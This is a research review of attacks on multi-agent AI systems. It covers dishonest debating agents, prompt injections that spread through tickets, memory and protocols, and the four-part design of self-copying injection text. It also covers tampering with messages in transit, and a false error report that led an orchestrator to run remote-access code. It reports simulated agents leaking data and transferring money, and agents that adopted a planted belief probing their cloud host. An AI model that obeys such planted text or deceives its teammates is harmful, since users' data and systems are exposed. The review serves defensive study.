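A dishonest agent can also make its answer look more popular than it is. In *MAD-Spear*, Cui and Du (2025) tested an attack in which a compromised agent sends several plausible but wrong responses as if they came from several agents. They intended the attack to exploit the other agents' tendency to conform.

In a group of four, an honest agent normally reads three answers from the others. If one of those agents is compromised and sends three wrong responses instead of one, the honest agent reads five, and the wrong answer leads three to two even if both honest peers are right. If the final vote counts each agent only once, the extra responses can affect it only by changing what the honest agents believe.

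The experiments in *MAD-Spear* used four agents built on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the first agent was always the compromised one. Across five sets of questions, Cui and Du found that their attack consistently lowered the debate's performance more than the comparison attack did. They also found that a more diverse group of agents did better in mathematics.

These results are consistent with conformity, but the invented responses contain reasoning as well as answers, so the reasoning may also have had an influence. Separating the two influences would require comparing several copies of a bare answer with one copy of a detailed argument.

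An honest agent that is often wrong and almost never changes its verdict can also affect a debate much as an adversary does. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* records debates among three honest agents, built on GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast. Qwen cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the source of a changed verdict, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three. Grok revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. The citation count relies on Qwen's own account of why it changed its verdicts, which may not be accurate.

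### A persuader trained for the purpose

The dishonest agents in the 2024 experiments had only instructions to mislead the others. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker trains the dishonest agent to persuade a particular group. The agent could send messages and declare answers like any other member, but it couldn't alter the honest agents or their communication channel.

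The group had three honest agents built on Qwen3.5-9B and one dishonest agent built on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They debated each of 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three times. After three rounds of discussion, each honest agent submitted a final answer. Ju and colleagues counted only those answers, so the dishonest agent could lower the result only by influencing the honest agents.

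The trained persuader cut the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% without an attack to 25.4%, and the accuracy of their majority vote from 69.1% to 25.6%. In a working system, the dishonest agent would not be identified in advance, so its vote would count too, and the group's final answer could be even less accurate.

Ju and colleagues also ran earlier methods of attack in the same setting:

| Dishonest agent | Honest agents right |
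|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Same small model, instructed but not trained | 61.0% |
| Method of Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% |
| Method of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% |
| Strongest earlier trained persuader | 42.8% |
| New trained persuader | 25.4% |

An adversary given only instructions lowered the group's accuracy by only about eight points, so an evaluation that relies on one could badly underestimate the risk. The trained agent was also effective on four sets of questions it had not seen in training. On medical exam questions, for example, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.7%. The trained agent had apparently learned something about persuading these agents that applies across subjects.

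For one question, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python. All three honest agents had correctly answered 10. The dishonest agent wrote out the addition, claimed that it came to 12, and said that the group had reached a consensus. One of the honest agents then agreed with "the calculation" and changed its answer to 12. It accepted a false statement that looked like a worked solution, even though the sum was easy to check.

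Ju and colleagues made persuasion easier by telling one of the three honest agents to be extremely suggestible and to prefer other agents' answers to its own. But that agent can't account for the whole loss. The 25.4% average covers all three agents, so even if the suggestible agent was always wrong, the other two averaged at most 38.1%. Those two had instructions to balance their own reasoning against the others' arguments.

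The format may also have contributed, because the honest agents had to give their argument in one to three sentences, which left little room to check a claim before answering. The attacker also had the honest agents' instructions and records of the group's earlier debates, which an outsider might lack. But it did not need the exact wording of those instructions. When Ju and colleagues rewrote the rules of the debate in two other ways, the attack kept 89% and 94% of its effect.

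Ju and colleagues used a different task to test larger groups and longer discussions. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 20, and the honest agents try to agree on one number. The task has no correct answer, so it measures whether a dishonest agent can prevent agreement, not whether it can spread a falsehood. With four honest agents and 20 rounds, the attack cut the share of games ending in agreement from 56.1% to 23.0%. With eight honest agents, the share fell from 48.7% to 22.9%.

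Allowing 50 rounds helped, but the groups did not fully recover. With 50 rounds, four honest agents agreed in 64.4% of games without an attack and 35.0% of games with one. Eight honest agents agreed in 55.4% and 38.4%, respectively. This task is very different from answering questions, but the results support the finding that extra agents and extra time are unreliable protection.

### Training honest agents to resist

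Ju and colleagues tried three filters that hide some messages from the honest agents. With these filters, the honest agents answered correctly 46.1%, 36.8% and 32.3% of the time against the trained persuader. The best filter recovered less than half of the 43.5 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. All three had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack.

They then used *adversarial training*, which means training a model on examples of attacks so that it responds better to them. Here the purpose was to make an honest agent keep an answer that it would have given without the dishonest agent's influence. The procedure had four steps:

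1. Run debates with the dishonest agent and record everything that each honest agent had read before it replied.
2. Ask the honest model for four replies to each recorded context, and for eight more if none of the four resists the attack.
3. Label a reply *consistent* if its answer matches the one that the same agent gave in the same round of an attack-free debate on that question. Label it *swayed* if it does not.
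4. Pair a consistent reply with a swayed reply to the same context, and train the model to prefer the consistent one.

The last step used direct preference optimization, a common method for training a model from pairs of better and worse replies. Let $h$ be what the agent has read, $y^+$ the consistent reply and $y^-$ the swayed one. Let $\pi_0$ be the probabilities that the original model assigns to replies, and $\pi$ those of the model in training. For each pair, training reduces the loss

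$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two ratios. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to give the consistent reply and less likely to give the swayed one. Ju and colleagues trained on 5,652 such pairs and kept another 644 to check the result.

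| Attack | Original honest agents right | Trained honest agents right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| New trained persuader | 25.4% | 68.8% |
| Strongest earlier trained persuader | 42.8% | 68.1% |

The training examples came from an earlier version of the new persuader and from different questions. The trained agents still resisted both the final version and another research group's earlier attack, so they had evidently learned more than how to recognize one attacker's phrasing.

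The procedure rewards an agent for keeping the answer from the attack-free debate, whether or not that answer was correct. Since the original agents answered only about 69% of the test questions correctly, a substantial minority of the preferred replies in training were probably wrong too. The method can therefore protect a group's existing accuracy, but it offers no obvious way to improve it.

The training could also make agents stubborn. An agent that ignores every argument can't be misled, but honest peers can't correct its mistakes either. Accuracy without an attack rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out stubbornness. Trained agents might accept fewer good corrections and still become more accurate overall because they also abandon fewer correct answers. To find out, researchers would need to count how often a trained agent gives up a wrong answer after an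 honest peer presents a sound argument for the right one.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker did not adapt. Ju and colleagues developed the dishonest agent against a group without defences, then used it unchanged against the filters and the trained agents. A real attacker whose old arguments stopped working could look for new ones. The defenders could then train their agents on the new attacks, but the experiment doesn't show which side would win. The 68.8% was therefore measured against an attacker that had not been developed against the defence, and the filters might also do worse against one that had.

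Susceptibility probably varies between models as well. In the number game, the same dishonest agent cut agreement from 92.1% to 28.8% in a group built on Mistral Small 24B, but only from 94.1% to 75.3% in one built on Gemma 3 12B. The two groups agreed about equally often without the dishonest agent, so a high agreement rate in an honest group is not evidence that it would resist a dishonest member. Ju and colleagues did not test the largest current models, groups that mix different models, or debates decided by a judge.

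Their agents also had no tools, which could matter a lot for claims that are easy to check. In the addition example, running the line of code in the question would have returned 10.

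## How planted instructions and altered messages spread

The dishonest debaters in those experiments already belonged to the group they misled. An outsider can reach the agents by planting an instruction in a document, so that the agent that reads it passes it on as if it were part of the work. A more elaborate instruction also tells each agent to repeat it to the next. An adversary with access to the team's messages can instead alter one in transit between two honest agents.

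### Planted text that an agent passes on as work

An adversary only needs to put text where one agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a support ticket. The agent that opens a customer's complaint might notice that it contains instructions. If it passes them on, the next agent sees only a request from a teammate, with no sign that an outsider wrote it.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how a planted instruction could spread between agents in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for support tickets and other internal requests. By default, ServiceNow's agents could find each other and ask for help. A user with few permissions could write an instruction into a ticket. When an employee with more permissions asked an agent to process that ticket, the agent could recruit a more capable agent to copy or change confidential records. The agents acted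 with the permissions of the employee who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the instruction, which made them confused deputies. AppOmni blamed the default settings, not a programming error. ServiceNow said it intended the agents to work this way, and it clarified its documentation.

In October 2026, press reports described similar weaknesses that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had found in systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate, and the French and US governments. They involved how agents communicate, including through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Mohiuddin calls the technique *protocol pivoting*, which the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines as getting in through one protocol and using the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another.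 For example, an agent might read a hostile instruction through MCP and delegate it through A2A, Google's protocol for assigning work between agents. The designers of each protocol had assumed it would operate alone.

The most serious flaw with a published score was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. Infobae gives its severity as 8 out of 10. An attacker could make the program send a request to a service inside a company's network that the attacker could not reach directly. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the addresses the program can contact. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored 2.7, and Rapid7 has also fixed it.

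Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about how the attack begins. Part of the Google case uses an even older technique, tricking a server into contacting internal addresses, which attackers were doing long before language models had tools. Google fixed the problem with an ordinary address check.

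The objection is weaker for what happens after the first agent reads the text. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) argues that a single model cannot fail in this way, because the attack spreads through the same trust relations that let agents cooperate. In its experiments, attacks through 14 injection routes on a team of six agents had an overall success rate of 31.2% before the researchers added defences.

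A fair test of Vervier's objection would compare a team with a single agent that holds all the same tools. An attacker would have to fool that single agent only once, so dividing the tools among several agents could make some attacks harder. But a teammate's request can fool an agent that the original document did not, as happened with Llama 4 in the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues. A company that tested each of its agents only against hostile documents would miss that weakness.

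### Instructions that wait in memory

An agent can also save planted text and act on it later. This happened in Emergence World 2, a simulation by the startup Emergence AI, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). Emergence AI released the results on 15 September 2026. The simulation had eight virtual towns with ten agents each, and most towns ran for 16 days. In each of seven towns, all the agents ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed models.

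Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the attack, which came in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. An unknown sender first sent the agents a link to a hostile page. The agents then received a similar message that appeared to come from another resident. In the last wave, the message itself contained the hostile instructions, so an agent did not have to open anything.

The town that ran on Grok had failed before the attack reached it. In each of the other seven towns, agents recognized the threat and warned their neighbours. Some still kept interacting with the hostile content, and in several cases agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science points out that someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

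According to 24 Канал's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, a Ukrainian article based on a Euronews report, one group of ten agents leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents.

On the tenth day, the researchers gave every agent a memo forged in the name of the town's administrator. It warned that people were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In every town, agents acted on the memo or repeated it before anyone checked it. A few agents in the DeepSeek town then checked it and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The agents in the Claude town took two days to publish a correction.

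Emergence ran each town only once, so these events show what can happen but not how often, and they are a poor basis for comparing models. Two other studies measured how often such attacks work. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), researchers used emails and calendar invitations to plant false facts and instructions in agents' memories. The attack planted the memory in 98% of trials on average, and the memory later took effect in 60%. It took effect less often in a memory system that presents memories as examples of past work rather than as established facts.

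In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents carried out or attempted a planted malicious goal in 546 of 1,200 runs, or 45.5%. Averaged over six models, the rate was 79% for goals related to the agent's task and 12% for unrelated ones. An agent administering a server, for example, has little reason to distrust a note about server administration, especially one it seems to have written itself. If a team shares its memory, the note can also reach agents that joined after the attack and never received the warnings.

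### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted request normally stops at the agent that carries it out. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested text that tells each agent to pass it on. The adversary still needs only one document that one agent will read. The text has four parts:

- an instruction to abandon the original task,
- a job for each agent, depending on its role and tools,
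- a space for data, which agents fill in as the text moves along, and
- an instruction to copy the whole text into the agent's output.

In one version, the attacker uses the text to steal data. An agent that reads web pages picks up the text and passes it to an agent with database access, which adds internal records to it. A programmer agent then writes code that sends the records to the attacker. In another version, the attacker uses the text to mislead the user. The last agent leaves out the copied text, so the user sees only the result, such as a recommendation to click on a malicious link.

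Lee and Tiwari tested this on teams built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in which agents such as a summarizer and an editor followed a document reader. For comparison, they planted text that made the first agent give the second an instruction but didn't ask any agent to copy it.

When every agent could read the full message history, self-copying increased the success rate of scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5. When each agent received only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, and attacks that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. With a partial history, the text stops spreading if one agent fails to copy it, whereas with a full history later agents can still read it. If each of five agents independently copied the text 90% of the time, it would get through all five 59% of the time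 ($0.9^5$).

Copying could also make an attack less effective. In data theft with more than three agents and a full history, the simpler attack without copying did about 8% better, probably because reproducing the text gave agents another chance to make mistakes.

Lee and Tiwari conclude that a stronger model is not necessarily safer, since their attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5. They also write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%, but these are probably percentages of the failed attacks, because they come from a breakdown of why attacks failed. If so, they don't conflict with the conclusion. They would mean that most failed attacks on GPT-4o failed because it ignored them, while most on GPT-3.5 failed for other reasons, such as the model copying the text incompletely.

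To see how such text spreads without a fixed order of work, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One agent in each town carried the text from the start. Let $x_t$ be the share of agents carrying it after turn $t$. If every conversation between a carrier and another agent passes it on, then approximately

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + x_t(1-x_t)$$

The number of carriers almost doubles each turn at first, then levels off as carriers increasingly meet each other. Starting from one carrier among 50 agents, the formula gives over 99% of agents as carriers after eight turns. In the simulation, the text reached all 50 agents after about 10.7 turns, and all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7. The larger town had five times as many agents but took only 2.3 times as long, as we'd expect when the number of carriers keeps doubling.

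The text spread this fast only because it also included a request for a high importance rating, which made agents more likely to retrieve it from memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the planted text 1.9 out of 10 on average, but 10 when it included the request. Without the request, the text stopped spreading after about three turns.

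Lee and Tiwari found that adding the sending agent's name to each message, which doesn't reveal who wrote the text, reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after they adapted the attack. Using the name and the symbol together stopped every attack they tried, all of which they had written by hand.

### Self-copying text and newer models

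More recent models resist some self-spreading text, depending on what it asks for. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, placed six agents on a shared coding project and gave one, which could only send messages, a belief and a drive to spread it. They had another model rewrite that agent's instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as converted only if its final file clearly advocated the belief.

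A belief in the dominance of AI systems over people spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, the agents that had adopted the belief stopped working on their task and probed the cloud system they were running on.

Mostly harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely, including among Haiku agents. In one case, a team with a coding task created a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" instead. The more resistant models therefore seem to have reacted more to the harmfulness of the belief than to a teammate's attempt to recruit them. An attacker could try to exploit this by making a request look harmless.

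Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune to the beliefs. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, that teammate rarely converted the others. But the researchers had selected the wording in teams where the first agent could reach everyone, so they had not selected for text that keeps spreading from one agent to the next.

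These results are hard to compare with those of 2024 because Papadopoulos and colleagues controlled one agent's standing instructions, which requires more access than planting a document. Their text also had to persuade the other agents rather than override those agents' tasks. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. All four researchers have ties to Anthropic, whose models did well. Every model that resisted the harmful belief now has a successor.

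*AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-copying instructions on five models. The researchers found that existing agent software already has the features these instructions need to spread. They expect slower spread outside the laboratory, because on a real channel other messages compete for the model's attention, platforms may shorten or filter long texts, and a person may notice a strange request to change an agent's configuration.

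### Messages changed in transit

An adversary who can alter messages doesn't need an agent to pass on planted text. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called "Agent-in-the-Middle". The adversary can read and change the messages sent to one victim agent, but can't alter any agent, tool or other channel. The adversary knows the agents' task but not their communication structure or models.

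The adversary uses a language model, $A$, to write instructions for the victim. At each exchange $t$, this model reads the intercepted messages $M^t$ and its own previous instruction $I^{t-1}$, assesses how far that instruction advanced the goal $G$, and writes a new one:

$$I^t = A(I^{t-1}, M^t, G)$$

The instruction reaches the victim through the channel that normally carries its teammates' messages, and the victim has no other copy to compare it with. The victim itself then writes the message that the other agents receive, so checking who sent it would reveal nothing wrong.

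He, Lin and colleagues tested the attack in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building teams of agents, with GPT-4o in every role. On biology and physics questions, they tried to shift the team's answer four letters along the alphabet, for example from B to F. On short programming tasks, they tried to add an unrequested function that scanned the names of files and folders on the user's computer. In a separate test on all the tasks, they tried to make the team refuse to help.

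The experiments used four communication structures. The chain and the fully connected group had three agents each. The tree had two parent agents with two child agents each, and each pair of children talked to each other before reporting to their parent. The random structure connected four agents differently for each task. The victim was one of the children in the tree and the second agent in the other structures. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the sets of tasks.

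| Framework and goal | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, changed answer | 90% | 43% | 47% | 46% |
| AutoGen, added function | 96% | 90% | 94% | 80% |
| AutoGen, refusal | 90% | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Camel, changed answer | 80% | 51% | 70% | 57% |
| Camel, added function | 98% | 94% | 96% | 75% |
| Camel, refusal | 94% | 83% | 91% | 78% |

Individual results ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables contradict each other in several places. For biology questions in Camel, one table gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the fully connected group, and another swaps the two figures. If the second table is correct, the Camel averages for changed answers would be about 60% for both structures.

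The added function succeeded more often than the changed answer in every structure. He, Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the extra function doesn't interfere with the requested one, so the other agents can accept it without giving up a correct solution. An answer of F contradicts the reasoning that led to B, and F isn't one of the options. The paper did not test this explanation, but the chain results support it. In a chain, the victim's teammates don't discuss its message with it, and in AutoGen the changed answer succeeded almost as often as the added function. A refusal also succeeds often, but users can see it, whereas they may never notice an extra function in a working program.

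Success also depended on when the victim spoke. In AutoGen's fully connected group, intercepting messages to the third agent instead of the second raised the success rate for changed answers from 43.9% to 95.3%, probably because no agent was left to object. The tone of the instructions also mattered. In the same group, with the second agent as the victim, the least persuasive of three versions succeeded 13.6% of the time and the most persuasive 43.9%.

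The researchers also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, again trying to insert the extra function. In MetaGPT, they succeeded at least 75.7% of the time, whichever of four agents they chose as the victim. They attribute this to MetaGPT's chain of roles and to its having no way to monitor or correct messages. The engineer agent in MetaGPT can test its code, but a test of the requested function won't normally reveal an additional one.

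In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded between 45% and 69% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, so the first two agents had little opportunity to influence the code. The other two take part in the coding phase, where they could put the function directly into the program.

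### Getting between two agents

He, Lin and colleagues base the threat on agents that run on different servers and communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. They don't discuss encryption. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the contents of a message and lets the receiving computer detect tampering. Someone who controls only a wireless access point between two agents could not carry out this attack if the connection used properly configured TLS.

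TLS protects only the connection between two computers. If agents communicate through a relay, the relay decrypts each message and encrypts it again before sending it on, so anyone who controls the relay can read and change the messages. Agents on the same computer may not use a network. Claude Code, for example, delivers messages through mailbox files, so a hostile program with permission to write to those files might be able to alter them without breaking any encryption.

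To reach either position, an adversary must break into part of the system or run a service that the team relies on, which is much harder than leaving text in a support ticket. The attack seems most plausible where agents from different organizations communicate through a third party. The success rates above apply only once the adversary is in place.

The receiver could detect a change made by a relay if the sending agent's program signed each message and the receiver's program checked the signature. A signature would not expose an instruction planted in a document, because the agent that passes it on is the message's real sender and its signature would be valid.

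## How the network's shape and its orchestrator affect the damage

When an adversary altered messages in transit, a changed answer got through more often in a chain than in a tree, where other agents could contradict it. A central agent that compares several answers to the same question can discard a faulty worker's answer, but the result then depends on the central agent.

Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of compromising any given agent, independently of the others. In a chain of four agents that don't check each other, one compromised agent is enough to spoil the result, so the risk is

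$$1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$$

Now suppose three agents do the same task and a fourth adopts the majority's answer. The adversary needs either the central agent or at least two of the workers. There is a 99.3% chance that at least two workers stay honest, so the risk is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.993 = 5.7\%$$

Almost all of this risk comes from the central agent's own 5%, which a single agent working alone would also face. Adding workers can't bring the risk below that. The calculation assumes that a compromised worker can't compromise the central agent, but in experiments with orchestrators it often can.

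### What one faulty worker costs

Huang and colleagues compared six systems, two for each of three structures, after making one agent in each faulty. They introduced the faults in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's role description so that the agent keeps doing its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and, by default, replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages with wrong ones.

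The four tasks were writing short Python programs, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences, and judging which of two replies was better. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

| Structure | Systems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD (two debaters and a judge), AgentVerse (four agents, including a solver and a critic) | 5.5% |
| Flat | Camel (two agents that refine an answer together), SPP (two to five agents) | 10.5% |
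| Linear | MetaGPT (five roles), Self-collaboration (analyst, coder and tester) | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical systems' small loss to an agent at the top that sees several versions of the answer. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which can't average 5.5%.

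Programming had the largest average loss, 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for judging replies and 4.7% for translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail its tests, whereas a translation keeps most of its score despite a wrong word. Errors in a program's behavior did more harm than syntax errors, which models recognize more easily. Agents in all six systems could also accept faulty code because a comment in it claimed that the bug had been fixed.

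AutoTransform reduced the performance of the GPT-3.5 systems by 11.4% and that of the GPT-4o systems by 18.2%, so the better model was not safer. Once teammates asked for corrections, GPT-3.5 agents tended to forget their instructions to make errors, while GPT-4o agents followed those instructions more faithfully.

Injected errors sometimes improved the result, by up to 12.1% when MAD judged replies with GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues give two explanations. An obvious error can prompt another agent to ask for a revision, which may also fix an existing mistake. In one example, a Fibonacci function already contained an error when the researchers added another, and the revision corrected both. An error can also restart a debate in which copies of one model keep repeating themselves. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since there were only 80 pairs of replies to judge.

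### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's role description to question the messages it receives from other agents. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors. The table shows the percentage of programs that Self-collaboration got right.

| Faulty agent | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
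|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Made by AutoTransform | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Made by AutoInject | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Together, the remedies recovered 96.4% of the loss from AutoTransform and 93.2% of the loss from AutoInject. Huang and colleagues tested them on only one other system, Camel, and only on programming tasks.

The Inspector has the same weakness as any central agent. It can read and rewrite every message, so an adversary who compromised it would have more power than one who could intercept a single agent's messages. None of these tests used a compromised Inspector.

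### Whether the structure made the difference

Two systems per structure are too few to isolate the effect of structure. The six systems also differ in their prompts, their number of agents and whether they can run code. In MAD, an honest debater works on the same question as the faulty one, while the faulty engineer in MetaGPT is the only agent writing the code. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of having a second agent do the same task.

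The mix of tasks also differed between structures. Self-collaboration and SPP only wrote programs, so the linear and flat results for the other three tasks each come from one system. If every combination of system and task counts equally, programming makes up two of the five combinations for each of these structures, but two of the eight for the hierarchical one. At the average loss for each task, the task mix alone would produce losses of 13.0% for the linear and flat structures and 10.6% for the hierarchical one. This difference is much too small to explain the gap between 23.7% and 5.5%.

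A more serious limitation is that the main comparison never made the judge faulty, so the 5.5% doesn't measure the damage from a faulty central agent. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues made the agent that gives instructions faulty instead of the one that carries them out. Camel's share of correct programs fell from 29.3% to 25.3%, and MetaGPT's fell from 26.8% to 22.0%. Both drops fit the trade-off, but each is only seven or eight programs.

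In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) argue that chains did badly because no agent in them could correct the faulty agent's work. They rebuilt the MetaGPT chain with newer open models and told the engineer to insert subtle bugs. In the basic version, a quality-assurance agent writes a report on the code, but no agent acts on the report. The other version adds a final agent, the Fixer, which repairs the code if the report lists problems. The table shows the share of 164 short programs that passed their tests.

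| Model | Honest engineer, no Fixer | Saboteur, no Fixer | Saboteur, with Fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 98% | 44% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84% | 60% | 81% |

With the largest Qwen model, the saboteur lowered performance by 53.7 percentage points without the Fixer and only 0.6 with it, even though the agents still worked in a chain. Larger models were better at both sabotage and repair. The result is limited evidence of repair, because this model could solve 98% of the problems unaided and may partly have rewritten the programs from scratch. The saboteur also did not try to deceive the Fixer, and subtle bugs in a large project would be harder to find. The chain also depends heavily on the Fixer, whose version of the code was final, so a compromised Fixer could undo everyone else's work.

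Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found nearly the opposite ranking to Huang and colleagues. They studied communication faults rather than attacks, by damaging, delaying or dropping messages in three kinds of team. The experiments used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks such as operating websites and repairing software. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%.

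Much of the contradiction comes from the labels. The flat team was a chain with an extra route that carried an undamaged copy of the worker's findings straight to the deciding agent. The hierarchical team had a supervisor but only one worker, so the supervisor had no other answer to compare with the worker's. When the worker's findings were lost on the way to the next agent, the flat team's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. When the fault came before or during the worker's task, the difference was under one point.

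The overall figures favour the flat team because five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the handover that its extra route protected. In some tasks, a right answer also counted as a failure if the evidence for it never arrived. Even so, switching to the flat team rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

The three studies support a common explanation despite their different rankings. A team withstands a fault when an honest agent can get the damaged information from another source or redo the work while it can still change the result. A hierarchy often meets these conditions, but a chain with a good corrector can too.

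### Connections and the spread of false information

More connections give honest agents more chances to correct each other, but they give a dishonest agent more listeners. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six agents, one of which argued for false answers. The agents, mostly built on GPT-4o-mini, answered the same question for ten rounds and read only their neighbours' responses. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the five honest agents lost between the first and last rounds.

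| Structure | Attacker's apparent position | True-or-false facts | Common sense | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 9.3 | gained 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Ring | All positions equivalent | 15.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Tree | Root | 18.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Star | Hub | 28.2 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Fully connected | All positions equivalent | 13.7 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected teams are more vulnerable, but their results don't support this as a general rule. The fully connected group has the most links, yet it lost less than the ring, tree and star on facts, and it lost the least of any group in mathematics.

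The attacker's position seems to matter more than the number of connections between agents. Yu and colleagues' centrality scores for the attacker match an agent at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. Their efficiency score for the star implies that its five outer agents form a ring, so each reads the attacker and two honest neighbours. In the fully connected group, each honest agent reads the attacker and four honest peers. The star's large loss may therefore come from having a dishonest agent at the centre rather than from having many connections. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to move the attacker around within each structure.

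This also helps explain why the chain did best here and worst in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues averaged the honest agents' own answers, so agents far from the attacker raised the chain's score. In a chain that divides up a job, the distant agents build on the faulty agent's work, so distance doesn't protect them.

Extra connections may help more against accidental failures than against deliberate deception. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams with more agents and more links withstood random agent failures better. In the star network, by contrast, the accuracy of honest agents facing one attacker fell from 74.9% with seven honest agents to 71.1% with nine.

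Connections between agents can spread a falsehood only if the agents that receive it find it believable. When the attacker defended prejudiced statements instead of false facts, honest agents in every structure still recognized at least 99.6% of the statements as biased.

### Why an orchestrator accepts a subordinate's report

An orchestrator uses its subordinates' reports to decide what to do next. If an agent reports that it couldn't open a file, a useful orchestrator tries another method or another agent. An outsider who can influence such a report can therefore influence which agent the orchestrator calls next.

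*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content an agent retrieves from the agent's reports on its progress, such as error messages. In the paper's attack, a malicious web page or file led the agent that opened it to report a false error and a supposed workaround. The orchestrator treated this as a problem with the task and called an agent that could run code. The first agent had become a confused deputy, because it passed on an outsider's request as its own status report.

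Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, all since replaced. They counted an attack as successful if the system ran a program that would give the attacker remote access to the user's computer. Average success rates for the five ways of coordinating agents ranged from 45% to 64%. These figures are approximate, since the results for individual models in the same table average between 49% and 77%. The attack succeeded every time against one combination of model and coordination method.

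Three older forms of prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when the user asked for it directly. So a model's refusal of a direct request is poor evidence that a team of agents built on it is safe.

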